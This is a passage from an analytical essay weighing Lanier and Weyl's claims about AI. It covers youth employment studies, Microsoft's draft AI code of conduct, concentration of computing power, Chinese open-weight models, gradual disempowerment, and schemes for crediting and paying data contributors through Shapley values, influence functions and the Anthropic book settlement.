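A designer could run a quicker test by comparing how well the tool does alone with how well it does when a person uses it. An employer has little reason to keep paying a person who adds nothing, and even a person who helps has to add enough to justify the wage. A bank might not pay $60,000 a year to raise a program's accuracy from 98% to 99%, though a hospital probably would. The result can also change as the tool improves. In chess, people improved on the programs' play for some years and then no longer could. Lanier and Weyl could ask developers to aim for a large gain from human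 help, and this might well lead to different products. But they could not promise that a product that needed people at launch would still need them after three years of improvements.

### Jobs in 2026

Economists usually begin by estimating how exposed each job is to AI, which is roughly how many of its tasks a language model could do or speed up. AI may either help people do a highly exposed job or replace them, so economists then look at what happened to employment.

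*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The same researchers' August 2025 paper, which used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, found a relative decline of 13% after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm, such as a bad year for sales. It found no similar decline among older workers in the same jobs.

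The 2025 paper also tried to separate extending people from replacing them. It used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to classify jobs by whether people mostly gave Claude a task to complete or worked through the task with it. Employment of young workers fell in the jobs where people mostly handed tasks over, but not in the jobs where they worked with Claude. This is some of the best evidence that the distinction is meaningful. But both groups used the same model, so the difference came from the work and how people used Claude, not from a choice by Anthropic between two kinds of technology.

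A gap of 19% does not mean that 19% of young people in those jobs lost them. If exposed jobs and other jobs each employed 100 young people, and 10 moved from the first group to the second, employment in exposed jobs would be 18% lower (90 against 110), although everyone would still have a job. Some of the real gap may come from such moves, which would fit the researchers' conclusion that AI has not displaced workers widely.

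The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to generative AI than in others, but it did not detect a fall in total employment. Both can be true. If a firm with 1,000 employees normally replaces the 100 who leave each year and now hires only 90, hiring falls by 10% and the workforce by 1%. French law also makes it costly to dismiss permanent staff, so a firm that needs fewer people may prefer to stop recruiting.

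The Canadian results are less worrying. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring fell in Canada too, but it also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must have hurt young Canadians, perhaps higher interest rates or a weak economy. The same thing could account for part of the fall in other countries, but it would not by itself explain why, in the United States and France, young people in exposed jobs did worse than other young people.

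Lanier and Weyl could fairly point out that none of these studies shows AI replacing much of humanity. But the American results do look rather like the translation agency, with AI replacing some beginners and perhaps helping their experienced colleagues. That would be a surprising reversal of the customer-support study, in which beginners gained most. A program that helps a beginner do a job well may, once improved, do the beginner's part alone. Employers who stop hiring beginners will also have fewer experienced people to promote in ten years, a loss that won't appear in current employment figures.

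### Microsoft's code of conduct

Companies that say they want AI to serve people usually write rules about control. On 14 September 2026 Microsoft, where Lanier and Weyl both work, released a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which covers the models the company develops itself. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) lists its main rules. The models must not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and no customer can override these limits. They must show their reasoning, keep to the goals of the task they are given, and accept correction or complete shutdown by authorised people. If a model passes work to other AI agents, those agents must follow rules at least as strict.

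BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) explains that, under the draft, a model that breaks a rule has failed even if it finishes its task. This is a sensible response to the break-ins of 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the attack on Hugging Face "a warning shot". The draft also states that Microsoft's AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might have rights, whereas Anthropic's equivalent document leaves open whether Claude could have moral status.

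Microsoft consulted experts, then invited the public to comment for six weeks. Weyl had complained that technocrats accept public input only in forms such as votes and "likes", so a plain-language document that anyone can criticise in their own words is an improvement by his standards. Microsoft still decides what to change. It plans to use the finished code in training its models from 2027, and testing will be needed to find out how reliably the models follow it.

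These rules also do not deliver what Microsoft promises. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* describes the company's aim as a superintelligence that serves people and does not replace them. Yet Microsoft predicts in its draft code that superintelligent systems will surpass human performance in most tasks within a decade, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026).

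Control means that a machine does what authorised people tell it to do, while complementarity means that it makes other people's work more valuable. An agent could keep a company's accounts, explain every entry, stay within its instructions and stop the moment the finance director tells it to. It would follow all of Microsoft's rules, and the company could still dismiss its bookkeepers. Being easy to control would make the agent a better replacement for them, because few employers would hand their accounts to software they could not control. Control by itself also does little to prevent the concentration of power that worries Lanier and Weyl, because the bookkeepers are not among the people authorised to instruct the agent.

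A helper can also extend someone without always obeying. Trainers teach guide dogs to refuse a command to step into the path of a car, and the dogs would be much less useful to blind people if they did whatever they were told.

A rule about complementarity would be hard to add to the code. Engineers can test whether a model stops when somebody tells it to. But a model that drafts contracts for the translation agency cannot predict whether the lower price will bring in 150 orders or 600, and the translators' jobs depend on that.

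## Does belief in autonomous AI concentrate power?

Belief in autonomous machines has probably helped a few companies gain power over AI, mainly by persuading investors to pay for computers long before customers do. But cost explains the small number of these companies better than belief does. Lanier and Weyl's claim about power combines several mechanisms. If nobody pays the people who supply data, the gains may go to whoever owns the computers. Investors may prefer automation to tools for collaboration, governments may accept central control to win an AI race, and the public may defer to companies that seem to know the future.

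### Who has the computers?

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend more than $720 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2026, nearly three times as much as in 2024. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts Amazon's forecast at $220 billion and Google's at about $200 billion.

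The companies that build the best-known models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta) probably used less than half between them. Some of the rest were used by smaller developers and by the systems that choose posts and advertisements for social media.

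That share could rise quickly. Suppose two developers together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their amount each year while the world total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five.

The number of leading developers has not fallen. In 2021 Siddarth and colleagues named OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook AI Research as the three dominant laboratories. All three, or their successors, are among Epoch AI's five, along with Anthropic and xAI. But few others could afford to follow. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as the year before. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, of which $70.7 billion is due within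 a year. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) puts the company's revenue for that quarter at $17 billion. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due.

### Unpaid users and scarce chips

Lanier developed the argument about unpaid contributors in his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?* He compared Kodak, which employed more than 140,000 people at its peak, with Instagram, which had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012. He argued that Instagram could be so small because millions of unpaid users made it valuable.

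The comparison leaves out the phone makers, who took over much of Kodak's business and employ many people. It also doesn't show that contributors go unpaid because nobody notices them. Instagram's users knew they were supplying the photographs, but no single user could have demanded money, because losing one person would hardly have affected Instagram. A novelist whose books make up a millionth of a model's training data has the same problem, even if the company publishes the name of every writer whose work it used.

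Lanier was largely right that the gains go to "whoever runs the computers", though probably more because chips are scarce than because contributors are invisible. Chips were scarce in 2026, so their owners could charge high prices. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of renting them had risen by about 30% that year. Even the owners have not yet kept much of the money, because they now spend most of their operating profits on AI. Contributors could also charge more if enough of them acted together to limit what they supply.

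### Replacing workers

In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth and colleagues put more of the blame on what engineers are trying to build. They argue that the leading laboratories are committed to surpassing people, making machines that work without them, and centralising money and decisions. They think the third commitment follows from the first two.

Their economic evidence concerns automation in general. New technology can displace workers from some tasks and create new tasks for them. In the United States, the two effects roughly balanced from 1947 to 1987, and workers' share of national income held steady. Then displacement sped up, new tasks appeared more slowly, and workers' share fell. Siddarth and colleagues cite an estimate that automation accounts for 50% to 70% of the rise in wage inequality.

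They argue that automation does most harm when a machine is only about as good as the person it replaces. Suppose a shop pays a cashier $20 an hour and switches to a machine that does the same work for $19. The shop saves $1 an hour. If the cashier's next job pays $15, the cashier loses $5 an hour, so the two together are $4 worse off. If the machine cost only $5 an hour, the shop would save $15, three times what the cashier loses. An engineer who tries to match human performance is therefore aiming for the smallest gain.

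This is a good argument against mediocre automation, but it does not show that belief in autonomous AI causes such automation. Siddarth and colleagues note that most of this automation did not use the tools people now call AI, and that the phrase "artificial intelligence" was less common in English in 2019 than in 1988. Employers evidently did not need to believe in autonomous AI to replace people. Siddarth and colleagues answer that industrial robots grew out of an earlier generation of AI research. That may explain where the robots came from, but a factory owner could buy one simply because it welded cheaply.

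Lanier and Weyl also consider the objection that capitalism is the real cause. They reply that social media companies train their systems to maximise clicks, which are a poor measure of long-term profit, so profit can't be the whole explanation. But a company that cares only about profit may still maximise clicks because it can count them by the end of the day. They add that cryptocurrency is at least as capitalist as AI and has done different kinds of harm, such as hacking and speculative attacks. This comparison is weaker because the two industries differ in what they sell as well as in their beliefs.

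An essay in Boston Review (2024) argues instead that the demand for central control came first and helped shape ideas about AI. Military agencies and large corporations funded early AI research in the United States, and they wanted faster administration and tighter control. Researchers gave them a picture of intelligence as the efficient pursuit of fixed goals, which suited them.

The same essay describes a program that gives reason to doubt that collaborative software spreads power. In the 1980s the computer scientist Terry Winograd gave up trying to imitate human intelligence and began designing tools to help people work together, much as Lanier and Weyl would recommend. With Fernando Flores he created the Coordinator, which asked office workers to label their messages as requests, promises or orders, so that everyone knew what to do next. Some critics complained that it mostly helped managers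 keep track of their staff. If investors moved their money from automation to collaborative software, its buyers would still include managers who wanted more control.

### A race with China

Lanier and Weyl wrote their essay to answer people who thought the West had to give up privacy to keep pace with China. Siddarth and colleagues call the competition a false one. They argue that if both sides pursue autonomous AI through huge central projects, a small technical elite will end up in charge in both places, whoever wins. They also point out that hope and fear can both lead people to favor relying on a few teams. People who expect AI to bring abundance want to concentrate money on a few brilliant teams, and people who expect disaster want a few careful teams to keep tight control.

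*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives more recent examples. Military analysts have compared AGI to nuclear weapons and warned of an arms race. President Trump endorsed Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that such talk turns AI companies into strategic assets and gives them more influence over the rules that apply to them.

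The history of the atomic bomb supports part of this. The United States built the bomb in secret and under military control, largely because scientists and officials feared that Germany would get one first. Near the end of the war, American investigators found that Germany had been far from building one. But the American bomb worked, and the secrecy continued after Germany's defeat. Similarly, a government might exaggerate China's progress in AI and still be right about how powerful the technology will be. In that case, its critics would do better to demand public oversight than to deny that the technology exists.

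Fear of AI does not always favour the companies that build it. A ban on superintelligence would take away much of their power and give some of it to governments.

### Who gets to describe the future?

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, studies how companies gain authority by describing the future. The paper is a close reading of two essays from the autumn of 2024: Sam Altman's "The Intelligence Age", which runs to about 1,000 words, and "Machines of Loving Grace", about ten times as long, by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Barkett finds four moves in both:

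1. The writer disclaims the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation, and goes on to forecast the end of most cancer and a doubling of the human lifespan.
2. The writer makes AGI look like the next step in history. Altman places an "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and sums up years of expensive and disputed research as "deep learning worked".
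3. The writer admits that there are risks but does not let them change the forecast.
4. The writer makes the company seem indispensable without mentioning its competitors, revenue or investors.

Barkett reasons that two competitors with different cultures would have tried to sound different if they could, so their position in the industry must lead them to tell the same story. But the companies are less independent than this suggests, since Amodei was vice president of research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Some of the evidence that both men call AGI inevitable is also weak. Barkett quotes Amodei's phrase "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", but Amodei was describing humanity's movement toward democracy and the rule of law.

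Barkett acknowledges a simpler, sceptical reading of the essays, in which talk of inevitability keeps a company's value high and talk of curing disease makes regulators friendlier. Barkett thinks this reading is true but incomplete, because the essays also help create the authority that the companies then use.

Showing that would require knowing how readers respond, and Barkett says clearly that a close reading cannot establish it. A researcher could give legislators two versions of such an essay, one that presents AGI as inevitable and one that presents it as a choice, and then ask them who should write the rules. The Sanders and Casar bill shows that the story has not convinced everyone.

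Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "deep hype" to explain why excitement about AGI lasts so long. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but deep hype concerns a promise so large and distant that nobody can check it yet, so investors can stay excited for years. The paper sorts statements by AI leaders into nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people will use it for, when it will arrive and what it will earn. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, international rivalry, human survival and ethics. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that vagueness helps to raise money because each investor can imagine a different payoff. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in a single round, though there was no agreed definition of AGI.

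This may well describe some investors. But Belsunces Gonçalves assumes that AGI is not technically feasible, so the argument can't also be evidence for that claim. Some of the promises are also easier to check than the theory implies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated in 2011 a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to treat AGI as achieved once it could generate $100 billion in profits, which is an odd definition of intelligence but can be checked against financial results.

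### Belief or cost?

The cost of training AI can concentrate power whatever engineers believe about autonomy. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and $50 a year to run for each customer. A company with 100 million customers needs $80 from each of them to cover its costs in the first year, while a rival with 5 million customers needs $650. The larger company can charge less, win more customers and spend more on its next model. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large passenger jets for similar reasons, and people don't attribute their dominance to ideology.

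The two explanations overlap, because belief can raise costs. A company that only wants to help lawyers draft contracts might be content with a modest model, while one that hopes to build a superintelligence will keep wanting a bigger one. But even investors who didn't share that hope had a reason to pay for bigger models after 2020, when researchers at OpenAI found that their models improved fairly predictably as they grew.

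To separate the effects of belief and cost, one can look at cases where only one was present. Many AI researchers of the 1960s fully expected machines to match people, but their machines were comparatively cheap and did little that customers would pay for. The belief helped a small group get public money. Boston Review quotes John McCarthy, who was pleased that the scientific establishment was "only minimally, if at all, consulted" about the military's funding of AI. But the belief didn't produce a handful of companies with a large part of the world's computing power.

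High costs seem to be enough to concentrate power, even without much belief in autonomous AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing before ChatGPT existed. By outside estimates, about half of Meta's AI chips in mid-2025 were used to choose which posts and advertisements to show, which doesn't require belief in AGI.

Belief probably matters more to the speed and timing of the spending. Investors gave OpenAI billions of dollars years before it had much to sell, and some of them must have expected far more than a better chatbot. Sales have since given investors another reason to spend. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. If revenue stalled and investors kept paying for ever larger models, that would support the ideology explanation, while cutting their spending to match what customers pay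 would weaken it. An experiment could also ask investors to value the same product with the same forecast sales, described to some as an assistant and to others as a replacement for staff. If they valued the replacement more highly, cost could not explain the preference for automation.

Siddarth and colleagues reword OpenAI's mission as "universal central planning". But a company that dislikes OpenAI's prices can switch to Anthropic or Google, whereas a Soviet factory could not choose another planner. The comparison would be more accurate if only one developer remained, or if all developers depended on the same owner of chips. There are already signs of such dependence. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of one data centre and part of another from its competitor xAI, for up to $15 billion a year.

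### China's open-weight models

Lanier and Weyl thought that belief in AI suited the Chinese Communist Party because both favour central control. Chinese companies have published the best open-weight models in the world, although on that view they should guard their best models closely. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model on their own computers, change it and build products on it without the developer's help. The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest American ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

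DeepSeek is an especially awkward example for Lanier and Weyl's argument because it shares the belief they criticise. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company was aiming for AGI and would keep publishing its work. In January 2025 it released its R1 model under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell it. So a company that operates under an authoritarian government and wants to build autonomous machines can still give its models away.

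The case has limits. Publishing weights is also good business for a company that is behind, because it attracts engineers, undercuts American prices and reassures foreign customers who would not send their data to China. Alibaba published most of its Qwen3 models in 2025 but did not release the largest, Qwen3-Max. The companies could stop publishing, or the government could tell them to. Running a model as big as R1 at full quality also takes a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so most people still use it on someone else's computer.

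The Chinese government can also control how people use AI in China while companies publish models for everyone else. Since 2023 it has required public chatbots in China to uphold "core socialist values", and R1 avoided questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. But foreign companies had R1's weights, so they could alter the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version retrained to answer such questions. The Chinese government could not have prevented this without blocking the release of R1's weights.

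Open weights are therefore evidence against the simple claim that belief in AI leads to central control, though not against the worry that an authoritarian state will use AI for surveillance. They fit the cost explanation better. Training a leading model is expensive, but copying one costs almost nothing, so a single company can give thousands of others a capable model by publishing its own. The people whose writing went into the model are still paid no more when it is released for free.

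### If machines really stop needing people

Lanier and Weyl fear that people will lose power because nobody notices that machines depend on people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a similar loss of power, but one that happens because machines and their owners actually stop needing people. Companies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and spend. As AI takes over these roles, an institution loses less by neglecting people, and one that keeps employing them out of kindness may lose to competitors that don't. This could happen without a machine rebellion or any single dramatic breakthrough, and Kulveit and colleagues think it could end in a permanent catastrophe for humanity.

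Countries that depend on oil revenue are a rough comparison. A government funded by oil instead of by taxes on its citizens has less reason to listen to the public, and many such governments do not. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil. If AI companies came to pay most of a country's taxes, whether its government still listened to the public might depend largely on how strong its institutions already were.

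*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) takes the danger described in *Gradual Disempowerment* seriously, but objects that scenarios of this kind assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people slowly lose their influence. That assumption is doubtful, because people losing their livelihoods could still vote and strike. They might slow the technology down, or make the transition much more violent than "gradual" suggests.

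The different explanations lead to different expectations about wages:

| Explanation | Wages | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| People's work is necessary but hidden | Low until contributors gain recognition and organise, then higher | Strong if contributors act together |
| Investors favour automation over new tasks | Workers' share of income keeps falling, but new kinds of work could restore it | Recovers if investment changes direction |
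| High costs leave few AI companies | Low for people who can sell their work only to those companies | Improves as more companies compete for workers |
| People's work becomes unnecessary | Eventually fall toward what a machine costs for the same work | Disappears, even for people who organise |

The last row follows from simple arithmetic. If an agent can do an hour of bookkeeping for $2 as well as a person can, few employers will keep paying a bookkeeper $30 for it. Publishing the names of the bookkeepers whose ledgers trained the agent would not change that.

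A strike is a good test because it shows whether an employer can manage without the strikers. Hollywood's screenwriters stopped work for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. The studios could not require writers to use it, for example, or treat its output as source material that would reduce a writer's pay. This matches the prediction in the first row of the table, since the studios still needed writers. If a similar strike failed in 2030 because the studios could make popular films without writers, that would support Kulveit and colleagues.

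The market for training data gives mixed evidence so far. Lawyers can earn $400 an hour for this work, so AI companies still need them. But the linguist lost his income when he ran out of questions that a model could not answer. Employment studies have found trouble mainly for young people in exposed jobs, not a general loss of work. The evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' argument would be stronger if pay also fell for experienced specialists, in one field after another, soon after models matched them.

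The two fears also give different reasons to doubt promises to share the wealth later. Altman and others have proposed that governments tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Siddarth and colleagues doubt such promises because the people who make them do little to share power now. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, there is even more reason for doubt, since the payments would have to continue after the recipients had lost the power to strike. Workers who expect to lose that power would be wise to seek shares in the companies, or legal rights to part of the income, while employers still need their work.

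## Could the people inside the systems be credited and paid?

AI companies could pay many more of the people whose work they use, but nobody can yet measure each person's influence on a large model well enough to base payments on it. A modest share of one company's revenue would also be too small for a billion people to notice much once it was divided, though it would matter to a million authors and specialists. Lanier and Weyl's main answer is that contributors should bargain together.

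### Data as labour

Lanier and Weyl made the economic case for payment with three colleagues in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2017). The paper argues that companies treat data as capital that they create by observing people, and so neglect users' part in producing it. In a summary of the same title for the Brookings Institution, Lanier and Weyl add that calling data "labor" matters because people take pride in work and do it better when they are paid.

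They blame the low price of data on monopsony, a market in which a few large buyers face many sellers and can keep prices low by buying less. Their evidence includes research by Arindrajit Dube and colleagues on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, where a 10% cut in pay drove away only about 1% of workers.

A user who acts alone in demanding payment will probably lose the service. Lanier and Weyl therefore want "data labor unions" that could call a strike and vouch for the quality of their members' data. They want the law to give users ownership of their data, and suggest that regulators consider a minimum data wage.

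Later in 2018, Lanier and Weyl developed the idea as "data dignity" in *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society*, published in Harvard Business Review. The Ethical Tech Project's *Data Dignity* quotes their aim of "a true market economy coupled with a diverse, open society online". Companies would pay people for their data, and people would pay for services that use other people's data. A family's gain would be what it earned from its data minus what it spent on those services.

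Organisations that Lanier and Weyl call mediators of individual data would negotiate wages or royalties for their members, much as unions do. Each could have its own rules. One might refuse to license medical records at any price, while another might look for the highest bidder. Noema's *A View Of The Future Of Our Data* describes a similar scheme as if it already existed. In that scheme, the law gives members control of each "data coalition" through votes, and anyone who dislikes its decisions can join another.

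In his 2023 *New Yorker* essay, Lanier applied data dignity to large models. He imagined someone asking a model for an animated film, in the style of an oil painting, with their children in a world of talking cats. A calculation might show that a few painters, cat portraitists, voice actors and writers had been essential to the result, and they or their estates would be paid. Lanier calls identifying these contributors working out the output's provenance, and the proposal depends on whether anyone can do it.

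### Three gardeners and a chatbot

Economists have a standard way to divide the value of joint work, called the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Each contributor's share is the average amount they add across every order in which the contributors could join.

Suppose Ana and Ben each wrote a guide to growing vegetables, and Chloe wrote one about roses. A company trains a gardening chatbot on all three. With only one of the vegetable guides, the company would earn $60 a month. With both it would earn $70, because they contain much of the same information. Chloe's guide adds $30 whatever else the company has, so all three bring in $100.

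| Order of arrival | Ana adds | Ben adds | Chloe adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | $60 | $10 | $30 |
| Ana, Chloe, Ben | $60 | $10 | $30 |
| Ben, Ana, Chloe | $10 | $60 | $30 |
| Ben, Chloe, Ana | $10 | $60 | $30 |
| Chloe, Ana, Ben | $60 | $10 | $30 |
| Chloe, Ben, Ana | $10 | $60 | $30 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **$35** | **$35** | **$30** |

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists four properties that make this division attractive. The shares add up to the total, people who contribute equally get equal shares, and anyone who contributes nothing gets nothing. And if the chatbot does two jobs, each person's total share is the sum of their shares for each job.

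A simpler method is to ask how much the company would lose without each person. It would lose $30 without Chloe but only $10 without Ana or without Ben, since the other vegetable guide would remain. Anyone whose writing resembles other people's is in roughly the same bargaining position as Ana and Ben. If the two bargain together, however, they can threaten to take away $70, which illustrates Lanier and Weyl's case for unions.

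The choice of formula also affects who will take part. In *Compensation Design*, Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026) study a company with a fixed budget and contributors who join only if the payment covers their costs. They find that Shapley payments can leave no stable outcome, meaning that somebody always has a reason to join or leave. Payments based on what the company would lose without each person always allow a stable outcome. If each person's costs are small compared with the budget, such an outcome also gives the company at least about half the value it could have had if it knew everyone's costs. But with a budget of $100, this rule would pay the gardeners $10, $10 and $30, and leave half the money unspent.

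People can also game a formula. If Ben registered his guide twice under different names, his combined Shapley value would rise from $35 to about $43, and the increase would come entirely from Ana's share. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) proposes a version of the formula that prevents a related trick, in which a copyright holder splits its data into several groups to get a larger royalty, from paying off.

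The amount of computing required is a more serious difficulty than any of these. The company needs to know what a model trained on each possible group of contributors would earn. Three contributors can form eight groups, counting the empty one, and thirty can form about a billion. For a billion documents, the number of groups has about 300 million digits. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* avoids trying every group by averaging over 64 random orders in which the sources could be added, which works for a few dozen sources. With a billion documents, even one order would require training a billion models.

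### Tracing an answer to its sources

Researchers usually settle for estimating how a model's output would change if it had never seen a particular document. They can estimate this from a single trained model with a method called an influence function, which has roughly three steps:

1. Calculate the document's gradient, the direction in which training on that document pushes the model's internal numbers.
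2. Calculate the same thing for the output.
3. Measure how well the two directions agree, after correcting for how sensitive the model is to a change in each direction.

The influence is *g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*d*, where *d* is the document's gradient, *g* is the output's gradient and *H* is a table of the sensitivities. For a model with 70 billion internal numbers, *H* would have about 5 × 10^21 entries, far too many to store, so engineers compress the gradients and approximate the table. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), one such shortcut, LoRIF, has made the method usable on models of that size.

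A method that runs on a large model may still give wrong answers. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 test on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The researchers looked for documents that supported a fact the model had stated, and found them among the 500 ranked most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. A payment system that used this ranking would often miss the people who had written the fact down.

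Sindlinger and colleagues investigated why, using models small enough to retrain. They trained one on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that linked the two halves of each fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed some sentences that mentioned only one half, when that half was a rare name. The first model got about 660 of the tested facts right, and the second still got about 400 of those right. It had evidently picked them up from other evidence or guessed correctly. In such cases, the result did not depend on the people who stated the fact most clearly.

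For each fact that did depend on the missing sentences, Sindlinger and colleagues examined the ten sentences that one leading method ranked as most influential. Only 19% mentioned both halves of the fact, and 66% mentioned just one. Some were fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These sentences may have helped the model, but few people would think a dateline deserves a larger royalty than an article about the city. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that relying on such rankings could lead to unfair compensation.

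A fact is harder to trace to its sources when many documents repeat it. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each one from. When each fact appeared in one document, a well-known tracing method called TRAK ranked that document first about 90% of the time. When each fact appeared in 50 documents, fewer than 10% of TRAK's 50 top-ranked documents contained the fact.

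Yu and colleagues also found part of the cause. The usual calculation multiplies each word's contribution by one minus the probability that the model gives it. If the model has learned a fact so well that it predicts the crucial word with 99% confidence, that word counts for only a hundredth of what it otherwise would. The method then averages over the whole document, which dilutes the word's contribution with those of irrelevant words. By removing the multiplier and counting only the highest-scoring words, they raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, though on a fairly small model with artificial facts.

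A different approach is to search the training data for the model's exact words. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which does this within seconds for models trained on trillions of tokens. It can show that a phrase appeared in somebody's blog, but not whether the model learned it there or would have written it anyway.

Disagreement between attribution methods would matter once payments depended on them. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. For instance, a record label might prefer a method that favours melody, while a singer might prefer one that favours voice. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) also predicts that the choice of method will affect who gets paid for AI-generated music.

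Lanier could reply that payment has never required perfect measurement. Societies that collect royalties for songwriters have long used samples of radio broadcasts to estimate how often stations played a song. But a station either played the song or did not, whereas attribution in a language model can mean different things. Someone checking a fact wants a page that states it, while someone seeking a royalty wants proof that the model learned from their page, and the two may not be the same page. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that the people affected first negotiate what they want attribution to achieve.

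### Paying for use instead of training

Tracing is much easier when an AI agent looks something up, because it reads a few sources rather than a billion. With ten sources, there are only 1,024 groups to consider when calculating each source's Shapley value. In May 2026 Parallel, a company run by Parag Agrawal, a former head of Twitter, launched a service that pays for this kind of use. The company estimates the Shapley value of each source an agent uses and promises higher payments for sources that are hard to replace or that help with valuable work (Parallel, 2026).

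Fortune (2026), which takes part in the scheme and so has an interest in it, reports that the other early partners include *The Atlantic* and several independent newsletter writers. The scheme is close to Lanier's proposal, except that it pays nothing for the writing used to train the model.

### How much would each person get?

At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue would come to $68 billion a year. If the company gave 10% of that to a billion people whose writing had helped train its models, each would receive $6.80 a year. If it gave them half, each would receive $34.

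In *Radical Markets*, Eric Posner and Weyl suggested that if AI became a large part of the economy, data payments might eventually bring a typical American family of four about $20,000 a year. At $5,000 a person, paying 340 million Americans would cost $1.7 trillion a year, 25 times Anthropic's annualized revenue. The industry may grow that large, but people outside the United States have contributed too, and the companies would still have to pay for their computers.

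In 2023, Lanier proposed addressing the problem of tiny payments by starting with the few people who contribute most to a particular result, and including more as unions and guilds developed. The same $6.8 billion split among a million people would give them $6,800 each. That could be a useful income, but the other 999 million people would get nothing.

Authors have already won larger payments for whole books. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) records that copyright owners had claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible books by April. The judge awarded the lawyers about $101.6 million, according to the Textbook & Academic Authors Association's *Bartz v. Anthropic Granted Final Approval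 by the Court* (2026), and other costs will come to about $21 million. This leaves roughly $3,130 for each claimed book, before interest. By default, the author and publisher of a trade book each get half, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*.

The table compares these sums with some licensing deals that news organisations have reported.

| Arrangement | Total | What contributors get |
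|---|---|---|
| 10% of Anthropic's revenue, split among a billion people | $6.8 billion a year | $6.80 each a year |
| Anthropic settlement | $1.5 billion, once | About $3,130 per claimed book, usually shared with a publisher |
| Microsoft and HarperCollins, 2024 | $5,000 per book for three years | $2,500 for the author |
| Google and Reddit, 2024 | About $60 million a year | Nothing from the deal for the people who wrote the posts |
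| OpenAI and News Corp, 2024 | Over $250 million in five years | Whatever the company chooses to pass on |

The settlement shows that a company can find and pay hundreds of thousands of contributors. The administrator sent notices to more than half a million possible claimants and reached someone for 99.5% of the books. But the settlement leaves the hard part of data dignity unsolved, because every book gets the same amount, whether or not it had any detectable influence on Claude. It also covers only books that had an identifying number and that somebody had registered with the US Copyright Office in time, so a blogger or a translator of manuals would have had no claim.

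### What the courts require

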